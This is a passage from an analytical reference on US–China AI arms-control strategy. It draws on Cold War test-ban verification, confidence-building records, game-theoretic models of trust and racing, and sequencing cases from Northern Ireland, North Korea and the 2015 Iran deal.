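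When the US Air Force began monitoring the cap in 1976, it reported that several Soviet tests were well over the limit. The next year, a scientific panel agreed that the formula needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested. The smaller correction reduced the chance of missing an illegal test but raised the chance of mistaking a legal one for a violation. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

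Random error in the yield estimates added to the confusion. American officials described their method as accurate to within a factor of two, which meant that 95 percent of estimates for a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Some told Congress that the Soviets could therefore test at up to 300 kilotons, twice the limit, although a test that size had less than a 1 in 40 chance of appearing legal and was just as likely to look like 600 kilotons. Combining three independent kinds of seismic measurement would have cut the random error from a factor of two to a factor of 1.5.

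The simplest way to settle the correction was for Moscow to reveal the true yields of a few past tests. The 1974 treaty required both countries to exchange such data, but only after they had ratified it. Some senators would not approve the treaty because they doubted that the United States could measure Soviet tests, a doubt the data might have eased.

At their Washington summit in December 1987, Gorbachev and President Ronald Reagan agreed to a Joint Verification Experiment. Each country would set off one nuclear explosion at its own site while the other's scientists measured it. The American method, CORRTEX, uses a cable in a hole about ten meters from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Reagan said he hoped the experiment would give the Soviet Union the information it needed to accept this method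 (Reagan Library, 1988).

The first explosion took place in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the second in Kazakhstan on September 14, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists. CORRTEX measured the Nevada explosion at about 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. Washington said the test was legal, and it may well have been, because CORRTEX had a margin of error of about 30 percent.

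A trial can therefore show how to interpret an instrument's readings as well as whether the instrument works. The drafters of the 1974 treaty had partly foreseen this problem and allowed each side one or two slight, accidental breaches a year. Anyone testing a power meter at a data center should likewise decide beforehand how far over a limit a reading must be to count as a violation.

On June 1, 1990, Gorbachev and President George H. W. Bush signed new verification rules that included the American method. The rules allowed each country to place cables near any test above 50 kilotons and inspect the site of any test above 35. The Senate approved the treaty in September, and it entered into force on December 11.

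The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. Capability to Monitor Soviet Compliance with the Threshold Test-Ban Treaty* (1990) reports that the new rules made cheating harder. Making an illegal explosion look like 150 kilotons would no longer be enough, because it would have to look like about 35 to keep inspectors away. Hiding a 300-kiloton test in a huge cavern would take years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. American experts had also learned more about Soviet geology and checked their seismic estimates against on-site measurements, which led them to lower their estimates of the size of past Soviet tests. The committee could now rule out major violations, but not a few slight ones.

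### What the experiment did and did not unlock

This case best supports the technical explanation, because the treaty's final rules used the method the two countries had tried out together. Van der Vink and Paine still think politics caused most of the delay. Carter set the treaty aside in the late 1970s because he wanted a complete ban on testing. The Reagan and Bush administrations opposed a complete ban and, in van der Vink and Paine's account, exaggerated the measurement problem to delay one. CORRTEX suited that purpose because it works only at a site prepared in advance, so it could never detect a secret test.

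Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had set up its own seismic stations around the Soviet test site and later sued the US government for its data, so he was not a neutral observer. But a Pentagon official who had just left the Reagan administration wrote in 1988 that some colleagues regarded CORRTEX's limitations "as virtues" for exactly this reason. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment also found that well-calibrated seismic stations would be about as accurate as CORRTEX.

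The Senate committee was less critical of the administration. It thought the United States had been right to seek stricter rules, since it could not tell whether the Soviets had cheated. It also thought on-site measurements were generally more accurate.

Both accounts agree that better data on the Soviet test site mattered, so the dependency was real but small. If both governments had wanted the treaty in 1977, they could probably have exchanged the yields of a few tests within months. The demand for cables beside the bomb looks more like a precondition that one side set than something the treaty depended on.

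The treaty also changed little once it was in force. Its cap was high because the US defense secretary insisted on at least 150 kilotons, after Nixon had proposed 100 and his arms control director 75. Between 1976 and 1990, the two countries carried out about 500 nuclear explosions while the treaty remained unratified. The last Soviet test took place on October 24, 1990, seven weeks before the treaty took effect, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet weapons test under the new rules.

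Some participants valued the personal contact more than the measurements. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, said the main result was the chance to talk with American nuclear physicists. Evgeny Avrorin, another Soviet scientist, said the two sides had developed "a level of trust in each other." The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, which includes both recollections, also describes the experiment as a product of the thaw under Gorbachev. The scientists came to trust each other after their leaders had decided to cooperate.

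### The American record with China

Trust-building measures between the United States and China have produced less than those between the United States and the Soviet Union. In January 1998 the American and Chinese defense chiefs signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement. It set up regular talks but, unlike the US–Soviet agreement of 1972, included no rules for how ships and aircraft should behave when they met.

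On April 1, 2001, a Chinese fighter jet and an American surveillance plane collided near the Chinese island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, the American plane made an emergency landing on the island, and China held the plane's 24 crew members for 11 days. American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. The consultations had not prevented the collision or given either side a quick way to discuss it. The two militaries agreed on voluntary rules for such encounters in November 2014, 16 years after the first agreement. The regular meetings may have kept them discussing the subject, but a long series of dangerous encounters gave both sides a reason to act even without the meetings.

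The phone lines between the United States and China have a similar history. Miller cites a 1971 American memorandum predicting that China could easily accept a hotline without attaching political conditions, but the two countries did not agree on one until 1998. They added a line between their defense ministries in 2008 and one for cyber incidents in 2016.

The defense line reportedly helped at least once. Ruhl recounts that in 2020 American officials learned the Chinese military feared a surprise attack, and General Mark Milley, the top US officer, assured his Chinese counterpart that none was coming. But when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Ruhl adds that most crisis calls are secret, so outsiders mainly hear about the ones that went unanswered or leaked.

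China has also suspended military contacts to show displeasure. It did so in 2010 over American arms sales to Taiwan and again in August 2022, when it canceled the maritime talks and other meetings after Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited the island. Contacts resumed after Biden and Xi met in November 2023. In these cases, whether the two militaries talked depended on the state of relations between their countries. In 1980 the United States was angry with the Soviet Union but kept the naval review because it wanted a place to raise complaints. China has more often treated military meetings as a favor it can withdraw.

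The maritime talks have continued, with interruptions, for more than 25 years, which helps explain why Godek and Elmgren chose them as a model for an AI dialogue. But the interruptions came when tension was high, which is when an AI incident would be most dangerous.

In September 2015 Xi and President Barack Obama announced that neither government would carry out or knowingly support the theft of business secrets by hacking. They promised to restrain their conduct but agreed on no way to check compliance. The evidence that China complied is mixed. The American security company FireEye found that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen steeply, but the fall began in mid-2014, over a year before the promise. By then the United States had indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking, and it later threatened sanctions. China was also reorganizing its armed forces, which may have disrupted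 some groups. In November 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said China was breaking its promise.

The understanding may have helped for a while, especially as a public standard that the United States could cite. But pressure seems to have changed China's behavior before the promise did. The improvement faded as relations worsened, and no verified limit on cyber operations followed.

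### Which explanation fits which case

| First step | What came next | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, June 1963 | Partial test ban, August 1963 | A shared scare improved relations; leaving out underground tests solved the technical problem |
| Incidents at Sea agreement, May 25, 1972 | First missile limits, May 26, 1972 | Better relations produced both |
| Helsinki measures, 1975 | Stockholm accord, 1986; missile treaty, 1987 | Mostly better relations, with a useful precedent for inspection |
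| Joint Verification Experiment, 1988 | Test treaty in force, 1990 | A technical problem solved, after relations had improved |
| US–China maritime talks, 1998 | Voluntary rules for encounters, 2014 | Unclear; repeated incidents may explain both |
| US–China defense phone line, 2008 | No limits on forces | No larger agreement to explain |
| US–China cyber understanding, 2015 | A temporary fall in hacking, already under way; no verified limit | Pressure, more than trust |

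Trust is not the best explanation in any of these cases, though it may have helped in some. The list is also biased toward small steps, because it includes most of the famous successes. Krepon mentions that North and South Korea agreed on an ambitious package but carried it out poorly, and that India and Pakistan agreed to exchange military bands and hold sailing races, which Pakistan put off after relations worsened.

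Krepon still believes that such measures played an essential role in improving East–West relations, made formal arms agreements easier to negotiate and strengthened existing ones. But he distinguishes a first stage of measures to avoid unwanted conflict, which need little political will, from a second stage of measures to build confidence, which need much more. He places India and Pakistan between the two stages, unable to move on while their dispute over Kashmir continues. Argentina and Brazil, which had no such dispute, agreed to open their nuclear programs only after civilian governments had replaced military ones. Krepon's examples therefore suggest that how far small steps lead usually depends on politics.

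Desjardins (1996) is more critical, arguing in *Rethinking Confidence-Building Measures* that diplomats have oversold these measures, which take as much painstaking negotiation as other ways of managing security and achieve less. According to Fisher, she also objected that the term had come to cover almost any cooperation between states, so governments might pursue the process at the expense of their security.

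Her complaint about the time these steps take fits Europe, where 11 years passed between the Helsinki and Stockholm agreements. It doesn't fit the hotline, which took six months from proposal to signature, or the Joint Verification Experiment, which took eight months from the leaders' agreement to the first explosion. Both had a narrow purpose that officials could state in a sentence. The rules for ships at sea were worth having, but the missile limits would probably have come without them, so her complaint about results is harder to answer if the aim is a treaty.

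## How much trust does an agreement need?

Trust explained little about how the Cold War agreements came about, and game theory suggests why. It defines trust as how likely a state thinks it is that its rival would rather keep a deal than exploit it. A state can agree to restraint without being sure of its rival if it expects to do better that way than by racing. That depends on what it could lose if the rival cheated and how soon it would discover the cheating.

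### A worked example

The numbers here are this reference's own illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose a state values the possible outcomes of an AI race like this:

| | The other side restrains | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| The state restrains | 4 | 0 |
| The state races | 3 | 2 |

This state likes mutual restraint best, so it has no wish to cheat. It only fears restraining alone. If *p* is the probability that the other side will comply, restraint is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice when

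4*p* > *p* + 2, which means *p* > 2/3.

At *p* = 1/2, restraint is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so the state races. If its rival has the same values and the same doubts, both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

Now suppose the rival takes a conciliatory step that 90 percent of states intending to comply would take, but only 30 percent of cheats. The new estimate is

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.45 / 0.60 = 0.75,

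which is high enough for restraint. A step like this is a costly signal, meaning that a state planning to cheat would be less willing to take it. If 80 percent of cheats would take the step too, the estimate rises only to 0.45 / 0.85, or about 0.53, and the state still races.

Agreeing to set up an incident channel is probably the weaker kind of step, because a government that planned to cheat would lose almost nothing by agreeing. Six weak steps would bring the estimate just above 2/3 if each were independent evidence, but a government that planned to cheat and took the first step would probably take the others too.

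Verification offers another way to reach a deal. Suppose inspectors catch cheating in time with probability *d*, and the state can then resume racing and get 2 instead of 0. Restraint is now better when

4*p* + 2*d*(1 − *p*) > *p* + 2.

At *p* = 1/2 this becomes 2 + *d* > 2.5, so restraint pays once *d* is above 1/2. More generally, the state needs *p* to be above 2(1 − *d*) / (3 − 2*d*):

| Chance of catching cheating in time | Trust needed |
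|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 75% | 33% |
| 90% | 17% |
| 100% | 0% |

The results depend heavily on how bad it would be for the state to restrain itself while its rival does not. If the state valued that outcome at −4, it would need 86 percent trust without verification. People may disagree about how much trust a deal needs because they disagree about how bad that outcome would be, which nobody can measure.

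The model also leaves out false alarms, secrets that inspectors might discover, domestic politics and the risk that both sides lose control of their AI. It covers a single decision, whereas real states can start small and adjust. It treats the rival's behavior as fixed, although a good chance of getting caught would deter some cheats and so raise *p* as well.

### Signals that a cheat would not send

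In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) concluded that states with little trust in each other can build it through costly signals if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. This is plausible because both kinds of state lose if a rival exploits them, but only the untrustworthy kind gives up a chance to exploit the rival.

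*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) explains Kydd's model as a game with two rounds. Each side decides whether to cooperate on a smaller matter, sees what the other did, and then decides whether to cooperate on a larger one. If the stakes in the first round are too small, cheats will cooperate to win trust they can abuse later, but if they are too large, even honest states will be afraid to cooperate. Kydd proved that some first-round stakes between these extremes always work, however low trust is at the start.

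The workable range can be narrow, though. The payoffs that Yoder and Haynes use imply that if each side sees a 20 percent chance that the other is trustworthy, the first matter must be worth 40 to 67 percent as much as the second. At a 10 percent chance, the range is only 20 to 25 percent, and diplomats could not judge the importance of a data center visit that precisely.

Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model by having people play the game in a laboratory. As Kydd predicted, trustworthy players recognized each other best when the first stakes were intermediate. But the effect was much smaller than the theory implied, and many pairs of trustworthy players still failed to cooperate. Low initial trust also made cooperation harder, although in Kydd's model it does not when the stakes are right. Governments have intelligence agencies and more time to think than laboratory players do, but the results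 are still a reason not to assume that officials will read a signal as the theory predicts.

Around 1960, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a more practical approach, in which one state would start by taking conciliatory steps on its own. The Harvard Crimson's *Osgood Urges Tocsin to Continue Pursuit* (1961) gives examples such as withdrawing from some foreign bases, or changing America's early warning system to work in both directions, which would show that the United States did not intend to strike first. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives Reduce Tensions 50 Years Ago and Today* explains that each step had to be small and reversible enough to be safe, but large enough to convince the other side that something had changed. If the rival responded in kind, the next step could be bigger.

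The Belfer Center says this approach helped bring about the 1963 test ban, after President Kennedy halted nuclear tests and the Soviet Union did the same. Fear following the Cuban missile crisis is at least as good an explanation for the treaty.

Osgood wanted steps to be reversible, but that also allows a state acting in bad faith to reverse them. Bidgood and Revill (2026) give nearly the opposite advice in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research. They examined three cases in which the United States or the Soviet Union acted first, and concluded that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when a step is hard to reverse and requires enough sacrifice to show real interest. They also recommend discussing the step privately before announcing it, so that the other side does not dismiss it as propaganda. Bidgood and Revill acknowledge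 that three cases cannot settle the matter.

The two kinds of advice are easier to reconcile if reversing a step does not recover what was lost by taking it. A government that stopped its largest training runs for three months could restart them the next day, but it could not get the three months back. A government that planned to cheat would be reluctant to lose that time, but an honest one would lose it too, and critics of restraint such as Chris McGuire would object to that.

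Rewarding every concession with another can encourage cooperation now but make it harder to build trust for later, a tension that *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* describes. If Beijing knew that Washington would match each concession, it would have a reason to make concessions whatever its intentions, and Washington would learn less from them about what Beijing intended.

### When inspection reveals too much

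If verification can replace trust, it is puzzling that states so rarely limit their weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that inspections good enough to catch cheating often reveal other military secrets too. In their model, one state might arm secretly and the other watches for it. The first state will keep a deal if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλG* − *k*.

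Here *λ* is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and *τ* is the chance that the other side detects a failed attempt. *S* is what the two sides together gain from the deal, *G* is what the cheater would gain from the new weapons, *k* is the cost of arming, and *δ* slightly discounts the future. The left side is the reward the cheater could lose, multiplied by the chance of losing it. The right side is the temptation to cheat.

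The faster a state can arm in secret, the better the monitoring has to be. This is a problem for a cap on AI training as low as the one in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a large data center could exceed it in little more than a day.

A deal therefore needs a minimum level of openness. Coe and Vaynman show that there is also a maximum, above which the inspecting state learns so much that it would gain more from using the information in an attack or an arms race than from keeping the deal. A deal is possible only if the minimum is below the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, there would be no maximum, and two hostile states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

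The worked example shows the same trade-off if accepting inspections leaks secrets and so lowers the state's payoff by *x*. At a trust level of 1/2, restraint is then the better choice only if the detection rate *d* is above 1/2 + *x*. If *x* is 0.3, the detection rate needed rises from 50 to 80 percent. If *x* is 0.5 or more, even perfect detection is not enough.

Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The agency that had hidden the programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. A state complying with an AI agreement could likewise refuse to admit inspectors to a data center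 for security reasons, and its rival could mistake the refusal for evidence of cheating.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can limit what inspections reveal. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realized it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own factories. The final rules were narrower. At one missile plant, for example, a sensor at the exit could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

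Coe and Vaynman suggest three things that could make the trade-off milder:

- *A third party* could inspect and report only whether a state was complying. Both sides would have to believe that neither had infiltrated it.
- *Better sensing from outside* would reduce the need for inspectors. Satellites did this for missile silos, and they can already find the largest data centers.
- *More open societies* are easier to monitor without inspections. This helps Beijing watch American companies more than it helps Washington watch Chinese ones.

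Private companies own many AI data centers, which is an advantage under this theory because inspectors at a civilian site usually learn less about a country's defenses than they would at a military base. But a data center may also hold a company's model weights, its customers' data and work for the government, so a visit could still reveal a lot.

The theory also fits AI less well because Coe and Vaynman assume that a state can always prove its compliance by granting enough access. That is roughly true of chips in a declared data center, but no amount of access to known sites would prove that a country has no hidden ones or that its researchers have stopped improving algorithms. They leave out false alarms too. They say that a modest number would not change their results, but that frequent ones would make a deal harder to sustain because a state could be punished even when it complied.

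Good monitoring also doesn't entirely remove the need for trust. A state with excellent inspectors doesn't have to rely on its rival's honesty, but the rival has to trust the inspectors' government not to misuse what it learns.

### Can knowing more make a race riskier?

The theories so far treat information about compliance as useful, but information about who is ahead can be harmful. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found this using a simple model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). The model randomly assigns each team an ability to build AI between 0 and *μ*. Each team then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, there is a 70 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of a disaster for everyone.

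A larger *μ* means that ability matters more than cutting corners. The model also includes enmity, which runs from 0, where a team doesn't mind losing to a rival, to 1, where losing is as bad as a disaster. For two teams at maximum enmity, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| *μ* | Teams know nobody's ability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
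| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |

These are not forecasts, but the reason for the pattern is clear. When all teams know each other's abilities, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. At maximum enmity, a lead of 0.5 allows a safety level of 0.5, and a lead close to zero allows almost none. When each team knows only its own ability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful, so the winner is dangerous only if both teams are weak.

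At lower enmity, openness can be safer than secrecy. With enmity and *μ* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67 percent when every team knows all the teams' abilities and 78 percent when each team knows only its own. Armstrong and colleagues add in a footnote that secrecy can make trust harder to build, which matters if the teams need an agreement.

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Two states again trade safety for speed, but a lead only improves a state's chance of winning. How much it does so depends on what they call decisiveness, *m*:

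chance of winning = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*m* × lead))

With a lead of 0.2, a state has about a 60 percent chance of winning when *m* is 2 and an 88 percent chance when *m* is 10. More decisive races are generally more dangerous because cutting corners raises a state's chance of winning by more.

Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. Learning a rival's position can calm a race if the two states turn out to be far apart, or intensify it if they are close. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main simulation, with enmity at 0.9, openness is safer when decisiveness (*m*) is below about 6, and secrecy is safer above that. They conclude that openness is better early on, when nobody knows which research will succeed, and secrecy is better near the finish. They also find that a race is more dangerous when the loser's safety choices matter as well as the winner's. That probably describes AI, since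 a Chinese model could cause a disaster even if an American one were ahead.

Their historical evidence is thin. They use the missile race of the late 1950s to show the danger of secrecy. American officials wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead and built missiles quickly, and by 1961 the United States had 40 missiles while the Soviet Union had four. They use the space race, which began after the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, to show the danger of openness. But these races involved the same two rivals at the same time, and Sputnik was launched on a Soviet missile. American officials could hardly have kept what they learned from one race separate from their fears about the other.

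It is unclear where the United States and China fall in these models. The estimates that put China six months to a year behind suggest a close race, in which better information about who is ahead could make both sides less careful. But nobody knows how decisive a lead of a few months would be. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), moderate uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence makes a mutual pause more attractive, because neither side is sure that it could win. Confidence that superintelligence is possible encourages racing, so each impressive new AI system may make a pause harder to agree on.

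Experimental evidence also suggests that relative position affects safety choices. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their unsafe choices were more closely related to the state of the race than to the level of risk or their own attitude to risk.

Verification can still matter. In the *Racing to Ruin* (2026) model, firms facing a high risk of disaster would stop if and only if their rivals stopped. When they cannot reliably see whether a rival has stopped, each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. These firms need to know whether their rivals have stopped, but they could learn that without learning who has the best AI model.

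### Which facts are safer to share

A warning about a failure helps the other side protect itself, but it can also reveal the sender's progress, as Ding (2026) explains in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*. Dangerous abilities appear more often in advanced models, so a laboratory that warns of one also hints at how advanced its own models are. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. The announcement alerted defenders that they had work to do, but it also revealed to competitors that such a model existed.

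Ding models a laboratory that can publish proof of a danger and a rival that then decides whether to speed up. The rival speeds up only if the warning makes it think the laboratory is probably ahead. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often and may withhold the most important warnings. Paying laboratories to report would produce more warnings, but it could also make the rival more likely to speed up after each one.

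The results still mildly favor sharing. Ding finds that if a laboratory's only reason to warn is to prevent an accident that would hurt it too, voluntary warnings reduce overall risk even if they sometimes make a rival speed up. Adding a narrower confidential channel alongside public warnings can also make each public warning much less likely to have that effect. The model is about companies, but a government would face a similar choice when deciding what to send through the US–China incident channel.

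Failures in released models are among the safest things governments might disclose, and failures in unreleased ones are riskier. Safety methods are usually good to share because making safety easier gives both sides less reason to neglect it, but some of these methods also make models more capable. Test scores of unreleased models and the dates of planned training runs are the riskiest to disclose in a close race, because they directly show who is ahead.

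Verified limits need more care because the same measurement can show both whether a country is complying and how it compares with its rivals. A meter that reported only whether a site had stayed under a compute threshold would reveal little about who was ahead. A chip registry has to reveal more, since inspectors need to know how many chips each country has, and that number is also a fair guide to how fast the country could develop AI if the agreement collapsed.

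## Must the steps come in a fixed order?

A chip registry reveals so much that a government may refuse to hand one over until it knows what limit its rival will accept. The rival may refuse to discuss limits until it has seen the registry. Both demands are reasonable, and together they can prevent any agreement.

Proposals for AI handle this problem in three ways. Under a strict order, governments finish each stage before starting the next. Under parallel work, they negotiate limits while carrying out smaller steps. Crisis readiness means preparing texts and tools now, because leaders who reject a limit today may want one after a disaster.

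### The best case for each approach

A strict order limits the harm from early mistakes. If China learned something useful from an exchange on testing and gave nothing back, the United States could end the exchange having lost only a little know-how. It would lose far more if it had already capped its own training. In *How the US and China can step back from the battle*, MacCarthy proposes starting with sharing information about risks, "with no expectation at this stage of reaching any agreement." Experts may also speak more freely when nothing they say can become a bargaining position.

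The best argument for parallel work is that some steps depend on each other. Engineers can't finish designing the instruments until diplomats have a rough limit in mind, since the limit determines how quickly inspectors must catch a violation. But diplomats need to know what inspectors could check before they can sensibly choose that limit. The Center for American Progress plan fits this approach, since it puts a hotline and pacing talks on the same agenda.

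Crisis readiness is based on the assumption that political will comes in short bursts. Governments agreed to the nuclear accident convention soon after Chernobyl and the partial test ban soon after the Cuban missile crisis. Negotiators could finish the test ban quickly in part because governments had already argued about it for years.

Chatham House, a London think tank, has worked out what such preparation would involve for AI. It finds that crises seldom produce new ways of governing and more often activate existing ones. Its main example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, in which countries agreed to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used mainly for cooling. The United States had led the drafting of an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, years before enough governments were willing to adopt one. Once they were, the existing draft left less work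 to do.

Chatham House sets three conditions for a text that governments can keep ready:

- States must settle its core beforehand, including the main obligations, the wording, how they will carry it out and, in general terms, how they will deal with violations.
- The text must come in separate parts, so that governments can choose the ones that fit the crisis and amend them later.
- Officials must be ready to use enforcement bodies that already exist, either alone or alongside new ones.

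The ozone example is weaker than it looks. The draft could be added to the Montreal Protocol, which had been in force since 1989, but AI has no working treaty to amend. Governments agreed to the Kigali Amendment after years of bargaining, not because of a sudden disaster. The example shows that having a draft saves time once states agree, but not that a crisis would make them agree.

The first condition also requires much negotiation in advance. Chatham House would make that easier by leaving the hardest questions about enforcement, shared costs and national sovereignty until states approve the text. For AI, those questions include whether foreign inspectors may enter a data center. If diplomats leave that question open, they will have to settle it during the emergency.

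States could agree beforehand on red lines that, if crossed, would trigger parts of the agreement. If someone used AI to design a biological weapon, for example, governments might have to start sharing reports on the threat. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, similarly proposes a pact built on shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Wagman thinks the two countries don't need to trust each other, but each needs enough confidence that the other is also constrained. Each side therefore needs some way to check that the other has applied the brakes.

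A RAND paper, summarized in Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026), starts from the premise that keeping open the option of working with China later serves US interests, and it proposes five lines of effort for doing so. Washington can do much of this contingency planning without Beijing's consent, and can avoid sharing sensitive methods too early. RAND warned in 2025 that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train a model to do so.

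A drawback of preparing alone is that Chinese officials are unlikely to sign a text they had no part in writing. Chatham House's plan for emergency teams would also leave out China, because the teams would come from allied countries' AI safety institutes, which already trust each other.

A crisis could also drive the two countries apart. Chatham House points out that rival accounts of where COVID-19 came from fed political division and conspiracy theories. If an AI agent shut down a power grid and each government blamed the other, they might not adopt a treaty even if one were already drafted.

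### Northern Ireland and the demand for weapons first

In 1994 the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had used violence for decades to try to end British rule in Northern Ireland, declared a ceasefire. The armed groups opposing it soon did the same. But the British government and the unionist parties, which wanted Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom, would not start all-party talks until the armed groups had given up some weapons. Statewatch's *NI* describes the resulting deadlock, in which the other side insisted on a settlement before any disarmament.

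The British and Irish governments asked three outsiders for advice: George Mitchell, a former US senator; John de Chastelain, a Canadian general; and Harri Holkeri, a former prime minister of Finland. In *Report of the International Body on Northern Ireland* (1996), they concluded that the armed groups would not give up any weapons before talks. Many of the people they consulted wanted the groups to do so but were convinced that they would not.

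Mitchell and his colleagues then looked at the fear behind each position. People who wanted weapons given up first feared that armed groups would use threats to influence the talks. Their opponents suspected the demand was "merely a tactic to delay or deny such negotiations," because nobody had seriously pressed it until months after the ceasefires began.

The report proposed a compromise. Everyone joining the talks would accept six principles, including a promise not to use or threaten force to influence the negotiations. Some disarmament would then happen during the talks, so that even modest steps could build confidence for more. An independent commission acceptable to all parties would judge whether disarmament was complete. Groups could destroy their own weapons if the commission could verify it.

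Mitchell and colleagues also wanted to protect people who cooperated. Police would not run forensic tests on surrendered weapons, and courts would not accept information from the process as evidence. This is a useful precedent for keeping information from a chip registry out of smuggling cases.

The compromise came too late to save the first ceasefire. In February 1996 the IRA bombed London's Docklands, accusing the British government of bad faith. It restored the ceasefire in July 1997. All parties to the talks accepted the principles, according to the Quill Project's *Northern Ireland International Body on Arms Decommissioning 1995-1996*, but they kept arguing over weapons during the negotiations. *Text of Document on Decommissioning* shows that participants had debated disarmament since mid-October 1996 without finishing the agenda of their opening session. The Irish Times' *Both governments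 to back Mitchell Report* reports that the British and Irish governments responded by proposing a commission to certify disarmament, a subcommittee on weapons and another on confidence-building measures.

The parties reached the Good Friday Agreement in April 1998, before the IRA had destroyed any weapons. In February 2000, Britain suspended the new power-sharing government because IRA disarmament had not started. The IRA began destroying weapons in October 2001, and the disarmament commission reported in September 2005 that it had finished. Dropping disarmament as a precondition made an agreement possible, but the parties disputed the order again when they had to carry the agreement out.

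Negotiators of an AI agreement could copy the parallel talks more safely than the delay in disarmament. While the IRA kept its weapons, everyone could still see whether its ceasefire was holding, because a bombing would be obvious. A secret training run would not be obvious in this way, so postponing verification until years after a cap took effect would be much riskier.

### North Korea and "action for action"

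On September 19, 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programs. It made the promise in the *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005), which it agreed with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. The other five offered energy aid, and the United States also assured North Korea that it did not intend to attack. All six agreed to act in phases, following the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action."

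The statement did not specify which action came first, set deadlines or name anyone to decide when a phase was complete. Arms Control Wonk (2005) noted that the statement was meant only to set out principles and that the sequence would not be discussed until November. North Korea wanted a light-water reactor, a type used to generate electricity. This was the most disputed item, and the others agreed only to discuss it "at an appropriate time."

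The same day, the head of the American delegation said Washington understood the appropriate time to mean only after North Korea had eliminated all its nuclear weapons and programs and "all parties" were satisfied with the verification (Hill, 2005, *North Korea -- U.S. Statement*). This reading turned a promise of matching steps into a strict order and gave each of the six governments a veto over whether the first stage was complete. The next day North Korea said it wanted the reactor before it gave up its weapons.

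The vague wording had helped six governments sign, but it left them without a plan. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. A new agreement in February 2007 worked better for a while because it paired specific steps by each side. North Korea would shut down its main reactor complex within 60 days and receive 50,000 tons of fuel oil in return. It completed the shutdown in July, about three months late, after a dispute over North Korean money in a Macau bank. In December 2008 the talks broke down over how to verify what North Korea had declared.

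Exact pairs of steps were therefore useful, but they could not replace an agreed method of verification. North Korea also had its own reasons for wanting nuclear weapons, and a better sequence of steps might not have changed them. According to *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research center at the University of Pennsylvania, North Korea is showing no interest in slowing its work on nuclear-capable missiles and other delivery systems.

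### Iran's dated steps and outside judge

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal avoided most of these ambiguities. Iran wanted relief from sanctions, while the United States, the European Union and the other powers wanted limits on its nuclear program. Neither side wanted to act first. EEAS's *Annex V*, the official implementation plan, solved this with a series of named days:

| Day | What brought it about | What followed |
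|---|---|---|
| Adoption Day, October 2015 | 90 days after the UN Security Council endorsed the deal | Both sides prepared the legal and technical changes |
| Implementation Day, January 2016 | International inspectors verified Iran's first nuclear steps | Many sanctions ended or stopped applying at the same moment |
| Transition Day, October 2023 | Eight years after Adoption Day, or earlier if inspectors found all Iran's nuclear material in peaceful use | More sanctions would end, and Iran would seek to ratify stronger inspection rules |
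| Termination Day, October 2025 | Ten years after Adoption Day, if the earlier UN sanctions had not returned | The UN would close the case |

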